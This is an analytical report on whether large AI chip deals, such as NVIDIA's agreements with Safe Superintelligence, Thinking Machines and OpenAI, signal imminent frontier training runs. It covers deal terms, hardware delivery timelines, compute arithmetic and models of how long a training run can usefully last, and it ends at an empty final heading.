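# Whether a large hardware purchase signals an imminent frontier training run

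## From a chip order to a released model

AI companies train their models on large numbers of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs. These companies or their suppliers often announce large deals to buy or rent the chips, but the companies say much less about how they use them. Observers therefore tend to treat an announced purchase as a sign that the buyer is about to start a major training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and that the model will soon follow.

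For example, on July 27, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a small company led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, would get access to its new Vera Rubin chips. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company's first model might be only days away. SSI had still released nothing by mid-November, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company. Globes based its timing on a remark by one of SSI's investors, not on the chip deal, so the episode is not a clean test of the inference from new chips to a new model. But it gives an idea of how soon people expect a model after a company gets new chips.

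### The stages in between

Roughly ten stages separate a chip order from a released model, and some of them overlap. Outsiders usually see the agreement and the release, and often the construction of the data centre, but most of the other stages happen in private.

An agreement is the easiest stage to observe, though an announcement can come before the terms are final. When NVIDIA and OpenAI announced a partnership in 2025, with NVIDIA intending to invest up to $100 billion, they still expected to spend the coming weeks finalising the details. Some deals include a priority allocation, which is a supplier's promise (or reported promise) that the buyer will get scarce new chips ahead of others. Companies often give the size of a deal in power and leave out the number of chips. A gigawatt of compute (computing power) means accelerators and supporting equipment that together draw one gigawatt.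 Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a machine with 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would draw a little over 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of a gigawatt, before networking, storage and cooling.

The chips must then be manufactured. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that a single manufacturer made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. Long gaps between agreement and working hardware still occur. In March 2026, NVIDIA and Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, announced a deal for at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, aiming to begin deployment early in 2027. Outsiders seldom learn when the equipment is delivered.

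The chips then need a building with enough power and cooling, and a network to join them. Chips networked closely enough to work on one job form a cluster. The network matters as much as the number of chips, because a large training run normally requires thousands of them to exchange results continually, while chips at scattered sites can answer users' questions without doing so. Construction is hard to hide because the largest data centres cover several football fields and need permits and an allocation of power. Most probably show up on satellite images, although an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site.

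Much less information is public from this stage on. Engineers have to test the cluster for faulty chips and connections before running a job that occupies the whole machine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of more than 500 large clusters and supercomputers, counts a cluster as operational when its owner could run a workload on at least 80% of it. Owners rarely announce that date. By default, Epoch AI records the first date for which it has confirmation, which is often a few months late. If the recorded date is too late, the lag from first operation to model release will look shorter than it was.

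Before committing to an expensive run, researchers also train small models to compare designs and data mixtures, and extrapolate from the results. They can do this because a model's performance on its training objective tends to improve smoothly as compute, data and model size increase, a pattern called a scaling law. Particular skills are harder to predict because they can improve suddenly. A lab can do much of this work on its old chips while it waits for the new ones, in which case the experiments add little delay. But it can also fill a new cluster with experiments for months, and an outsider has no good way to tell which is happening.

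Pretraining is the long first phase of training proper, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A frontier training run is one whose compute is close to the largest used in any run up to that date. No run reaches its chips' full theoretical speed, and the share it does reach is called its utilisation. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster exactly at the second threshold would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the first at full speed, and about 29 days at an assumed utilisation of 40%.

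Companies seldom announce the start of pretraining, which a chip purchase supposedly signals. Sastry and colleagues noted that before the 2023 executive order on AI, even the US government typically learned of advanced new models only when the public did. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the model's reasoning and behaviour. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. In 2024 post-training typically used far less compute than pretraining. Developers have since put much more compute into it, so it can now occupy a large cluster by itself.

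Then the developer, and sometimes outsiders, test the model for dangerous abilities and other faults. This stage can delay a finished model for reasons unrelated to hardware. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners". The US government had asked for the restriction to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. Anyone estimating the release date from a chip delivery would also have had to predict that request.

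### Three claims about a purchase

People who call a purchase a signal may mean that it makes a large run possible, or that it shows the buyer is planning one, or that one is near. These claims need different evidence, but an argument for one is often mistaken for an argument for another.

The easiest claim to defend is that a purchase makes a large run possible. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, the compute in a leading run grew about sixteenfold, and better chips supplied a factor of two at most. Developers had to cover the remaining factor of eight mainly by spending more on larger clusters. A company therefore has to keep acquiring hardware to stay at the frontier, and has to acquire a great deal to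 reach it. But a purchase relieves the hardware constraint only once the chips are running, and a lab also needs data, algorithms and people who can put them together.

Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) made the claim about planning explicitly, reading the Thinking Machines deal as a sign that Murati meant to compete at frontier scale instead of building tools on other companies' models. That reading seems fair, since few companies would commit to a gigawatt with only small models in mind, and the announcement itself mentioned frontier model training. But the announcement also mentioned platforms for customers, which need chips for inference (running a finished model to answer users or do tasks). The total size of a deal does not show how the buyer will divide the chips between training and inference.

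A plan to train a model also does not show that a good one already exists. When the SSI deal was announced, Sutskever said his company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". FutureSearch pointed out that NVIDIA's backing for this research was an endorsement of a research direction by a business partner and investor, not an independent assessment of a frontier model.

Showing that a run is near requires dates. Throughout this report, "imminent" means that a frontier training run starts within six months of the day of the forecast, which for a chip deal is normally the day of the announcement. The Thinking Machines deal was announced in March 2026, so its six months ended in September, but the companies did not expect to begin deploying the chips until early 2027. On their own timetable, no run on those chips could have been imminent when the deal became public, however serious the plan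 was. The lab could have started a run sooner on other hardware, but the new chips would not have made that run possible.

A six-month limit also keeps the claim from being trivially true, since nearly every leading developer will start another large run within several years, whether or not it has just signed a deal. Even six months is a long window for the busiest developers. If a lab starts one frontier run a year at regular intervals, a forecaster who doesn't know where the lab is in its cycle should already give a 50% chance that the next run starts within six months. This is the base rate, the probability of a run in that period before considering the purchase. How far the purchase should move the forecast from the base rate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the purchase is if a run is imminent than if it is not.

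A chip purchase and a model release are separate events, and either can happen without the other. A model that appears a few weeks after a chip deal was almost certainly trained on older hardware, since a lab would hardly have time to install the new chips, train on them and test the result. SSI, for example, reportedly used Google's TPUs for its early experiments. A lab can also finish a run without releasing anything. SSI has said it wants to avoid product cycles and has only one product in view, a safe superintelligence, so its silence in November 2026 is weak evidence about whether it had started a large run by then.

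### Why outsiders watch the hardware

Chips are an indirect guide to training, but people use them because the other ingredients are even harder to observe. Sastry and colleagues made this argument in 2024 as part of a case for governing AI through compute. Data and algorithms are intangible, and someone can copy them at almost no cost while the owner keeps the original. Talent is difficult to measure, but accelerators are physical objects from a short list of suppliers. An inspector can count them and look up their speed, and two companies cannot use the same computing power at once. Large numbers of accelerators also need buildings and electricity on a scale that is difficult to conceal.

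This may give governments an early warning. One policy the paper discussed was using public information about how much compute a developer has to estimate what it can build, now and later. Officials who knew that a run was coming could ask for tests or security measures before the model existed, but they would need to know roughly when the run would happen. A warning that arrives two years early competes with many others, and one that arrives after the run has ended is of little use for this purpose.

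Investors care when a model will appear because much of a young AI company's value lies in models it has not yet shown. Globes reported that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. Forecasters need the timing because their questions have deadlines. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* gave SSI a 3% chance of showing anything at all in 2026, after the rumour of August had come to nothing. FutureSearch also gave a 60% chance of some public result before 2029. Both forecasts took the same chip deal into account, so a reader who treated the deal simply as a sign that "a model is coming" could not tell whether to expect one in 2026 or later.

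Proponents of watching compute also acknowledge that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. Identifying them would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems, and to separate AI work from everything else that most data centres do. The 2023 executive order had separate reporting requirements for clusters and training runs, which would have been unnecessary if knowing about a cluster were enough to know about its training runs. Epoch AI's database has fields for a cluster's chips, power, cost, location and known users, but none for the models those users trained.

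## What purchase and priority-allocation deals promise

Companies almost never publish the contracts behind large chip deals, so outsiders have to rely on press releases, listed companies' filings with securities regulators, and news stories about both. Press releases are partly advertising, but shareholders can sue a company that overstates a deal in a regulatory filing. Filings are therefore often where a company admits that it has not yet signed a deal it has announced.

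### Five kinds of agreement

A "partnership" between a lab and a chip supplier can contain any of five kinds of agreement, and often contains more than one. Contracts vary, but these are the usual terms:

| Agreement | What binds the parties | What has a date | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm order | Quantity, price and payment | Delivery | What the buyer will run on the chips |
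| Cloud contract | Payment for a stated capacity, often for years | Start of service, if the building is ready | Which models the customer trains or runs |
| Reservation or priority allocation | A place in the queue, sometimes with a deposit | A rough delivery period | Final quantity, and whether the buyer takes it up |
| Letter of intent | Very little | Targets | Nearly everything, until the parties sign a full contract |
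| Supplier investment tied to chips | The money, once any conditions are met | Closing date or instalments | How much of the money buys chips |

A report that a lab has bought chips may not mean that it has placed a firm order. NVIDIA's accounts suggest that few firm orders reach far into the future. In its quarterly filing of August 26, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported $3.2 billion of revenue still to come from customer contracts longer than a year, of which it had already billed all but $244 million. Its revenue in the previous three months alone was $96.2 billion. By then it had announced partnerships of a gigawatt or more with both OpenAI and Thinking Machines. If the partners had placed firm orders for all of that hardware, the $3.2 billion should have been much larger. Perhaps they order in smaller batches as each delivery approaches, or buy through a cloud company that does. Either way,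 NVIDIA seems to have announced the partnerships well before most of the orders were placed.

Labs often rent chips from a cloud company instead of owning them. A cloud contract can commit a lab to years of payments, which makes it better evidence of serious plans than a letter of intent. But service usually can't start until a data centre is finished.

Announcements tend to leave out details that determine how firm a reservation is, such as whether the buyer has paid a deposit and what the supplier owes if the chips arrive late. When chips are scarce, a buyer with no settled use for them can still benefit from reserving them, since it can decide later or rent the capacity to someone else.

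Letters of intent and memoranda of understanding record what the parties hope to agree on. In August 2026, NVIDIA signed memoranda with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure and warned in its filing that such arrangements "may not lead to definitive agreements".

Supplier investments can be just as conditional. In the same filing, NVIDIA listed $25 billion of promised investments in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, all "subject to certain contingencies". One possible condition is that the hardware is installed first. Under its 2025 plan with OpenAI, NVIDIA would have paid in stages as each gigawatt of chips came into use.

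### Safe Superintelligence

In April 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its cloud division would sell TPU access to SSI, which was then ten months old. The same week, Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Alphabet and NVIDIA, which compete to supply accelerators, had both invested in the company. Nineteen months later SSI still had not released a model. The TPU deal did not lead to an early launch, although outsiders do not know whether a large training run followed it.

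The NVIDIA partnership of July 27, 2026 combined an investment in SSI, access to chips and joint work on NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA described the investment as already made, but the increase in compute was still to come. The money and the Vera Rubin chips "will allow" SSI to expand its compute about tenfold. The release did not give the number of chips, a power figure, a price or a delivery date. The companies did not disclose the size of the investment, though eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) and Globes both put it at about $5 billion.

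The often-repeated 12-month period comes from a post on X in which SSI wrote that Nvidia's investment would "let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months" (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). That gives SSI until late July 2027. A run would count as imminent only if it started by late January 2027, so SSI could keep its promise and still receive most of the chips after that date.

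SSI has also not disclosed how much compute it had before the deal, so "tenfold" does not give an absolute size. FutureSearch forecast, based mostly on the NVIDIA deal, that SSI would have about 0.25 gigawatts in 2028. If a tenfold increase took SSI to that level, it would have started with about 25 megawatts, roughly what 20,000 H100 chips draw by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that SSI's compute was fairly small in scale before the deal and that even afterward SSI would have about a quarter of the power that Thinking Machines announced.

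Several accounts add a promise of priority that is not in the official release. Noqta (2026), a technology site, wrote that SSI had secured "priority access" to Vera Rubin, and FutureSearch used the same phrase. The release does not use the words "priority" or "exclusive". It refers only to "access", as does the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The contract has not been published, so it might still include a priority clause. The difference matters for a forecast because any customer gets access, while a promise to put SSI ahead of other buyers would suggest that it wanted the chips urgently or that NVIDIA thought it should have them early.

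Sutskever's remark about research worth scaling up is better evidence about SSI's plans, because he added that a big NVIDIA computer "will let us do so". SSI wrote in its post, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Taken at face value, these remarks mean that SSI had results from small experiments but had not yet tried the research at full scale, at least partly because it lacked the hardware. They support the claim that SSI was planning a large run, and SSI explained more about the purpose of its chips than buyers usually do. The remarks also imply that most of the work was still ahead. FutureSearch made the same inference, writing that a lab that has just bought ten times its compute for a new run is "usually at the start of something".

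The rumours of August 2026 pointed the other way. They began in July, when Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, the investor behind the Globes report, said on a podcast that SSI would launch a model in August. Globes added that some AI experts thought people close to Sutskever were already testing the model, and that a Toronto researcher had posted about a remarkable model from an unnamed company. The article also described a supposed breakthrough that would let the model update its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) while reading a document. Baker was at least a named person with a stake in the company, but the rest was speculation.

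Even if Baker had been right, SSI would have trained the model on older hardware, because NVIDIA only began production shipments of Vera Rubin some time between July 27 and August 26. An observer who saw a chip deal in July and a model in August might easily have made the mistake of connecting them.

According to FutureSearch, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration as of November 26, 2026, so nobody could identify the hardware behind an SSI model. The company's updates page had carried no new posts since the partnership. In August, FutureSearch had given a 38% chance that SSI would release or announce something before 2027. It later cut that to 3% because SSI had not launched anything and the year was running out, although the chip deal had not changed.

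### Thinking Machines and OpenAI

The Thinking Machines deal of March 2026 is less definite about size and timing than it first appears. Axios reported that the lab had "committed to use" a gigawatt of compute beginning early in 2027. In the joint announcement, NVIDIA wrote that deployment was "targeted for early next year", which is weaker than a commitment. That target covers only the start of deployment, and the companies gave no date for the full gigawatt. A first delivery of 50 megawatts, a twentieth of the total, would meet it.

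As with SSI, NVIDIA made what it called a "significant" investment of undisclosed size in Thinking Machines, and the two companies agreed to design training and serving systems together. The deployment date had not arrived by the start of December 2026, so it was too early to know whether Thinking Machines would get its chips on time.

The terms of OpenAI's deal with NVIDIA have changed considerably since the companies announced it on September 22, 2025. The original letter of intent covered at least ten gigawatts of NVIDIA systems, which NVIDIA said would amount to millions of GPUs. NVIDIA planned to invest up to $100 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt if it paid in equal instalments. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, but the announcement gave no dates for the other nine.

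More than two months later, NVIDIA and OpenAI had still not signed, Fortune (2025) reported. NVIDIA had meanwhile told its shareholders that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" on what it called the OpenAI "opportunity", as quoted by Wccftech. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares replaced the $100 billion plan early in 2026. The hardware side of the deal seems to have gone better than the financing. Tech Times reported in June that OpenAI would be an early Vera Rubin customer, with shipments due that autumn. But the promise was to deploy a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and a first shipment could be far smaller.

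In August 2026 OpenAI and NVIDIA signed another deal, for a site in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI would lease data centres there from a developer, SB Energy, and NVIDIA would cover part of the cost if OpenAI defaulted. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reported that the planned guarantee had shrunk from $250 billion to under $120 billion shortly before signing. The final cap was $105 billion.

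NVIDIA's $105 billion guarantee protects the value of the property, as the headline of Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026) suggests, and does not pay for any chips. In a copy of the guarantee attached to its filing, NVIDIA listed the underlying costs as data centres, power and transmission. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project With as Much* (2026) reported that OpenAI could eventually secure about 8 gigawatts at the site. NVIDIA's guarantees cover leases for 4.25 gigawatts, and it has the option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. Bloomberg put the first of the nine data centres at 800 megawatts, a tenth of the 8 gigawatts. It should open in NVIDIA's 2029 fiscal year, which starts around the beginning of February 2028, so the earliest likely opening is about 18 months after the signing.

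None of these dates is consistent with an imminent run on the new hardware. The Thinking Machines deal and the OpenAI letter of intent both set first dates more than six months away, and the Ohio site was further off still. Only SSI's announcement is compatible with an imminent run, because it gave no delivery date and came just as NVIDIA was starting to ship the chips. But the lack of a date is weak grounds for expecting early delivery, especially when SSI has allowed itself a year.

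### How NVIDIA decides who gets chips

NVIDIA has not published a formula for dividing scarce chips among its customers. In August 2026 it acknowledged "certain supply constraints" while shipping both Vera Rubin and the previous generation, Blackwell. In a filing that month, it disclosed that competition regulators, including those of the EU, the US and China, had requested information about how it allocates its supply and why it invests in companies that develop AI models. These requests do not show that NVIDIA favours the labs it invests in.

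The filing gives some idea of the practical conditions a buyer has to meet. NVIDIA wrote that its customers need land, power, a building shell and capital before they can use its systems, and that they may postpone purchases if they have no data centre ready. Most customers have to pay soon after delivery, while some with strong credit ratings get between 90 days and a year. Others pay in advance, and NVIDIA received $15.6 billion this way in the first half of its fiscal year. According to NVIDIA, AI developers and smaller cloud companies often cannot get long-term contracts or cheap loans on their own. A young lab with excellent research could therefore lose out to a less innovative customer that has a finished building and a good credit rating.

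Fortune reported that NVIDIA itself orders memory, networking equipment and other components more than a year in advance, often under contracts it cannot cancel, and may be left with surplus stock if customers change their plans. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter of 2026. These commitments give NVIDIA good reason to line up customers long before it can deliver, so the date of an announcement may depend more on its production planning than on a lab's research progress.

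Some buyers get early hardware without any training plan of their own. In the spring and summer of 2026, NVIDIA began making agreements with selected cloud companies that buy its systems to rent them out. NVIDIA promises to rent whatever capacity they cannot sell, typically for six years, and by late July these promises came to $36 billion. The cloud companies can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers better terms. They intend to serve startups, model developers, businesses, research organisations and governments, many of whom may not have signed up when the chips arrive. These customers might use the machines for anything from a frontier training run to answering customer-service questions. A large purchase by such a cloud company therefore shows that it expects demand for compute, but gives almost no indication of when any particular lab will start training.

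### Why NVIDIA invests in its customers

NVIDIA may have invested in SSI because it saw unusually promising research, or because it wanted to secure a customer who would otherwise buy from Google. Both could be true, but each would lead a forecaster to a different conclusion about how close SSI was to a model.

The evidence that SSI's research is promising comes mostly from SSI and NVIDIA, which both gain if people believe it. In a press release, they said that NVIDIA made the deal after "obtaining rare access" to work that SSI keeps secret from nearly everyone. NVIDIA employs people who could judge such work, and if the reported $5 billion is right, it had a strong incentive to look carefully. The statement deserves some weight, because outsiders have almost no other evidence of how good SSI's research is.

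NVIDIA's other investments make its choice of SSI look less selective. The value of its holdings in private companies and similar assets rose from $3.8 billion in July 2025 to $47.9 billion a year later, partly through gains on earlier stakes. Including shares in listed companies, its equity investments totaled $99 billion. It had also backed SSI in April 2025, more than a year before SSI announced that its research was ready to scale. In November 2025, according to Rev's transcript *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, NVIDIA named SSI and Thinking Machines among seven developers that were "all scaling compute aggressively". Because NVIDIA backs many labs and describes several of them in the same terms, its backing gives outsiders little help in telling which one is close to a major run.

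NVIDIA has been fairly open about its commercial reasons for investing in AI labs. Alpha Spread's summary of one of its earnings calls reported that investments in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were meant to deepen technical ties, earn good returns and extend the reach of CUDA, the software that developers use to program NVIDIA's chips. A lab that builds its tools around CUDA has a reason to keep buying NVIDIA hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that when NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the investments in November 2025, he recalled delivering an early AI supercomputer to OpenAI in 2016. OpenAI was then a small research group and later became one of the largest users of NVIDIA's chips. By that precedent, a stake in a lab could pay off many years later even if the lab had nothing to sell and no model coming soon when NVIDIA invested.

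Globes thought SSI would probably repay NVIDIA's $5 billion investment by buying its processors. If SSI spent the whole sum this way, NVIDIA would get its $5 billion back and keep a stake in SSI. At NVIDIA's gross margin of 75%, the hardware would cost it about $1.25 billion to make. The investment would therefore be profitable if the stake were worth more than about $1.25 billion, a quarter of its price, so NVIDIA would not need to think very highly of SSI's research to invest.

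This calculation works only if NVIDIA could not have sold the same chips to someone else. When chips are scarce, supplying SSI means giving up a $5 billion sale to another customer, so the stake costs NVIDIA the full $5 billion. Since NVIDIA reported supply constraints in August 2026, the deal was probably a more serious bet than critics of "circular" financing allow, at least for any chips it delivered that year. SSI would also spend some of the money on staff, buildings and cloud fees, which would not come back to NVIDIA.

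SSI's earlier use of TPUs made it an especially attractive customer for NVIDIA to win. Sutskever called the partnership a "big bet on the Vera Rubin platform", and Google would surely have preferred that he choose its own chips. NVIDIA went further in Ohio, where the site must host only NVIDIA hardware, with limited exceptions, in return for the guarantee. That clause restricts what OpenAI can install there but gives OpenAI no exclusive claim on NVIDIA's chips, a distinction that headlines about "exclusive" deals can easily obscure.

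If NVIDIA would have invested in SSI because of its founder and its history with Google, whether or not a large run was close, the likelihood ratio for the investment is near one, and the investment should hardly change a forecast of the run's date. Changing suppliers could even delay the run. Code tuned for TPUs needs further work to run as well on NVIDIA's chips, so SSI's engineers may have to adapt and test their training software before using the new machines at full scale.

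## How soon a training run can follow a purchase

How soon a training run can follow a chip deal depends on what the buyer still has to obtain. Renting machines already in service may take only days. If the buyer has to construct a building first, the wait is usually more than a year.

### From order to working cluster

Epoch AI has estimated how long a lab must wait at different levels of spending on compute. Each row gives the main constraint at that level:

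| What the lab waits for | Rough investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

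These rough figures date from when the largest AI cluster Epoch AI knew of drew about 300 megawatts. Hardware has since become more expensive. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) on August 26, NVIDIA put its potential revenue from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems at $40 billion, so a gigawatt deal now costs more than anything in the first five rows.

The first row applies only to fairly small training runs. Cloud companies often let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months, sometimes at a few hours' notice. Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for a run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. A lab that wants to rent a hundred times as much computing capacity usually has to wait for someone to build it.

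The six-month figure for purchased chips applies to buyers that already have somewhere to put them. Meta, for example, needed about six months to add 10,000 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips to an existing research cluster. Construction times vary much more. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days, though Epoch AI would have expected it to take one to two years. Epoch AI estimated a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site, which is planned to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. Large sites usually open one building at a time, so a lab may be able to start training in the first building while work continues on the others.

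An outsider who counts from the announcement can easily overestimate the remaining wait, because construction may have begun long before the deal became public. For example, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin changed hands in mid-2023, the public heard of the project in 2024, and completion was due in 2026, about three years after the sale but only about two after the announcement.

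Glenn Lockwood, who helped run a very large training cluster at Microsoft before moving to the technology company VAST, has described what happens after delivery. Labs have tended to train their biggest models on some of the first chips off the production line, with new processors, network cards and packaging around them. Rare faults that factory tests miss appear once a large job starts, often with error messages nobody has seen before. Engineers then have to debug the machine around the clock while somebody pays for idle chips. Lockwood gave no typical delay, but a new generation of hardware probably needs more of this work than one labs have already used for a year.

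### Vera Rubin's first year

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin went from first samples to general rental in a little under a year. In early 2026, apparently February, chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors that NVIDIA had sent customers the first samples that week. TechRadar's *The new Nvidia age has begun* quoted her as expecting production shipments in the second half of the year. Customers can use samples to adapt their software and test the design, but a handful is too few for a frontier training run.

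Jensen Huang said at the Computex trade show in early June that the Vera Rubin platform was in "full production", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*, but customers were not yet receiving the systems in quantity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that NVIDIA began ramping up component production in the spring and made its first revenue shipments of complete racks in August. NVIDIA confirmed on its August call that production shipments had started that month. A forecaster who took the June statement as the delivery date would have been at least two months early.

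A few customers got racks sooner. *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that systems were running at four cloud companies by July 22. One of them, Google Cloud, was already serving Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup whose co-founder said that it was "up and running almost immediately". This is the fastest start on record for the platform, but the startup had early access and help from both suppliers' engineers, and it was still testing its infrastructure.

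Other customers could rent the systems from the cloud company CoreWeave by October 1, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, began offering them on December 1, according to the announcement *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026).

Customers had to share a limited supply. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) covers the first quarter of Vera Rubin sales, which ended on October 25. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the $20 billion in Vera Rubin revenue bought about half a gigawatt. NVIDIA said its 4.25-gigawatt Ohio project could hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt. Customers worldwide therefore received perhaps 175,000 Vera Rubin GPUs that quarter, and every major cloud company had placed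 orders. A single lab could have assembled a very large cluster only by getting a large share of them.

Supply is growing quickly, but NVIDIA expects it to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. AWS, one of NVIDIA's biggest customers, agreed in August 2026 to take 2 million more GPUs, and even it will receive them in stages until about July 2028. A company that orders now without a priority allocation may be far back in the queue.

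### How long the computation takes

Once the cluster works, the length of the run follows from a simple formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That chip speed is roughly right for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation in the 16-bit arithmetic that labs have commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

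With a tenth of the chips, or 10,000, the same 90 days give only 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as nine days on all 100,000. To match the original run, the smaller cluster would need 900 days, or about two and a half years. If faults and untuned software halved utilisation from 40% to 20%, the original run would take twice as long, or 180 days.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much of a large order has to arrive before training can start. NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that Vera Rubin trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the previous version, on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Suppose each new chip is twice as fast as the ones in the example. A first delivery of 50 megawatts, about 18,000 chips, would then take around eight and a half months to perform 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A full gigawatt would take less than two weeks if the work divided perfectly among the chips,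 which it would not at that scale. Thinking Machines could therefore attempt a run of this size long before it had the full gigawatt, but probably not with the first few racks.

### Stopping in time, and waiting for better chips

A lab with few chips can usefully train for only a limited time. While its run continues, chips of the same speed get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods, so a rival that started later will eventually overtake it.

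Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a small calculation. A lab wants as much compute per dollar as possible by a fixed deadline and has to choose when to buy its chips and begin. Suppose the computation that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate *g* per year. If the lab starts at time *S* and the deadline is *T*, its total is proportional to

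e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

If the lab waits, the first factor rises because the lab gets better chips, and the second falls because the chips have less time to run. Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives *T* − *S* = 1/*g*, so the best run length is one divided by the rate of progress.

Hardware alone was improving at a rate of about 0.28 per year, which gives a maximum run length of 3.6 years. Better algorithms added about 0.54 to that rate and cut the maximum to 1.2 years. Budgets were growing faster still, so a lab that had to fix its budget at the start would do best with a run of six and a half months. A case added to the article in May 2026 assumes that the lab can buy more chips during the run but that its algorithms stay fixed, which gives about ten months.

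Epoch AI later updated the inputs, estimating that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, equivalent to exponential rates of about 1.10 and 0.30. The limit on run length is one divided by the sum of these rates, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs had lengthened by about 40% a year across 38 leading language models released after 2020. If that continued, they would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

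The calculation gives an upper limit on the length of a run, but it is a weaker guide to what labs do. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a critique of the 2022 article, found that past runs were consistent with every version of the limit except the shortest. However, the data did not support the article's account of how developers choose a run's length, and the critique concluded that two of the model's assumptions were false. One weakness is that few labs have a fixed deadline, although Sevilla and colleagues answered that labs that trained for much longer or shorter than the optimum would lose to labs that stayed close to it.

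The ceiling on run length is more useful for forecasting when a run will end than when it will begin. If a cluster is ready six months after a deal and the lab starts at once, pretraining should end within about 15 months of the deal, and sooner if the run takes 90 days.

The same reasoning can make it sensible to postpone a run until new chips arrive, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose a job would take 90 days on the lab's present cluster and 45 days on a new one that is twice as fast. Waiting finishes the job sooner only if the new cluster is ready within 45 days. More generally, if the new cluster is *s* times as fast, waiting saves time when the delay is shorter than the old running time multiplied by (1 − 1/*s*). If a lab expects chips that will arrive in six months and double its speed, waiting saves time only for a job that would take more than a year on its present cluster.

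Large labs with good clusters should therefore usually start a run on the chips they have and use the new ones for the next run. Epoch AI thinks developers can also, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run already under way. In that case, the frontier run might begin before the purchased chips arrive, or even before the deal is announced.

A lab whose present machines are far too small, however, may finish sooner by waiting for new ones. If SSI has a job that would take three years on its old hardware, and its compute does grow tenfold, waiting would save time as long as the new hardware was ready within 2.7 years. SSI's remark that it now has research worth scaling is consistent with being in this position. Such a lab has good reason to start training soon after the chips are ready, though it can't make them arrive earlier.

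### Runs that last hours or days

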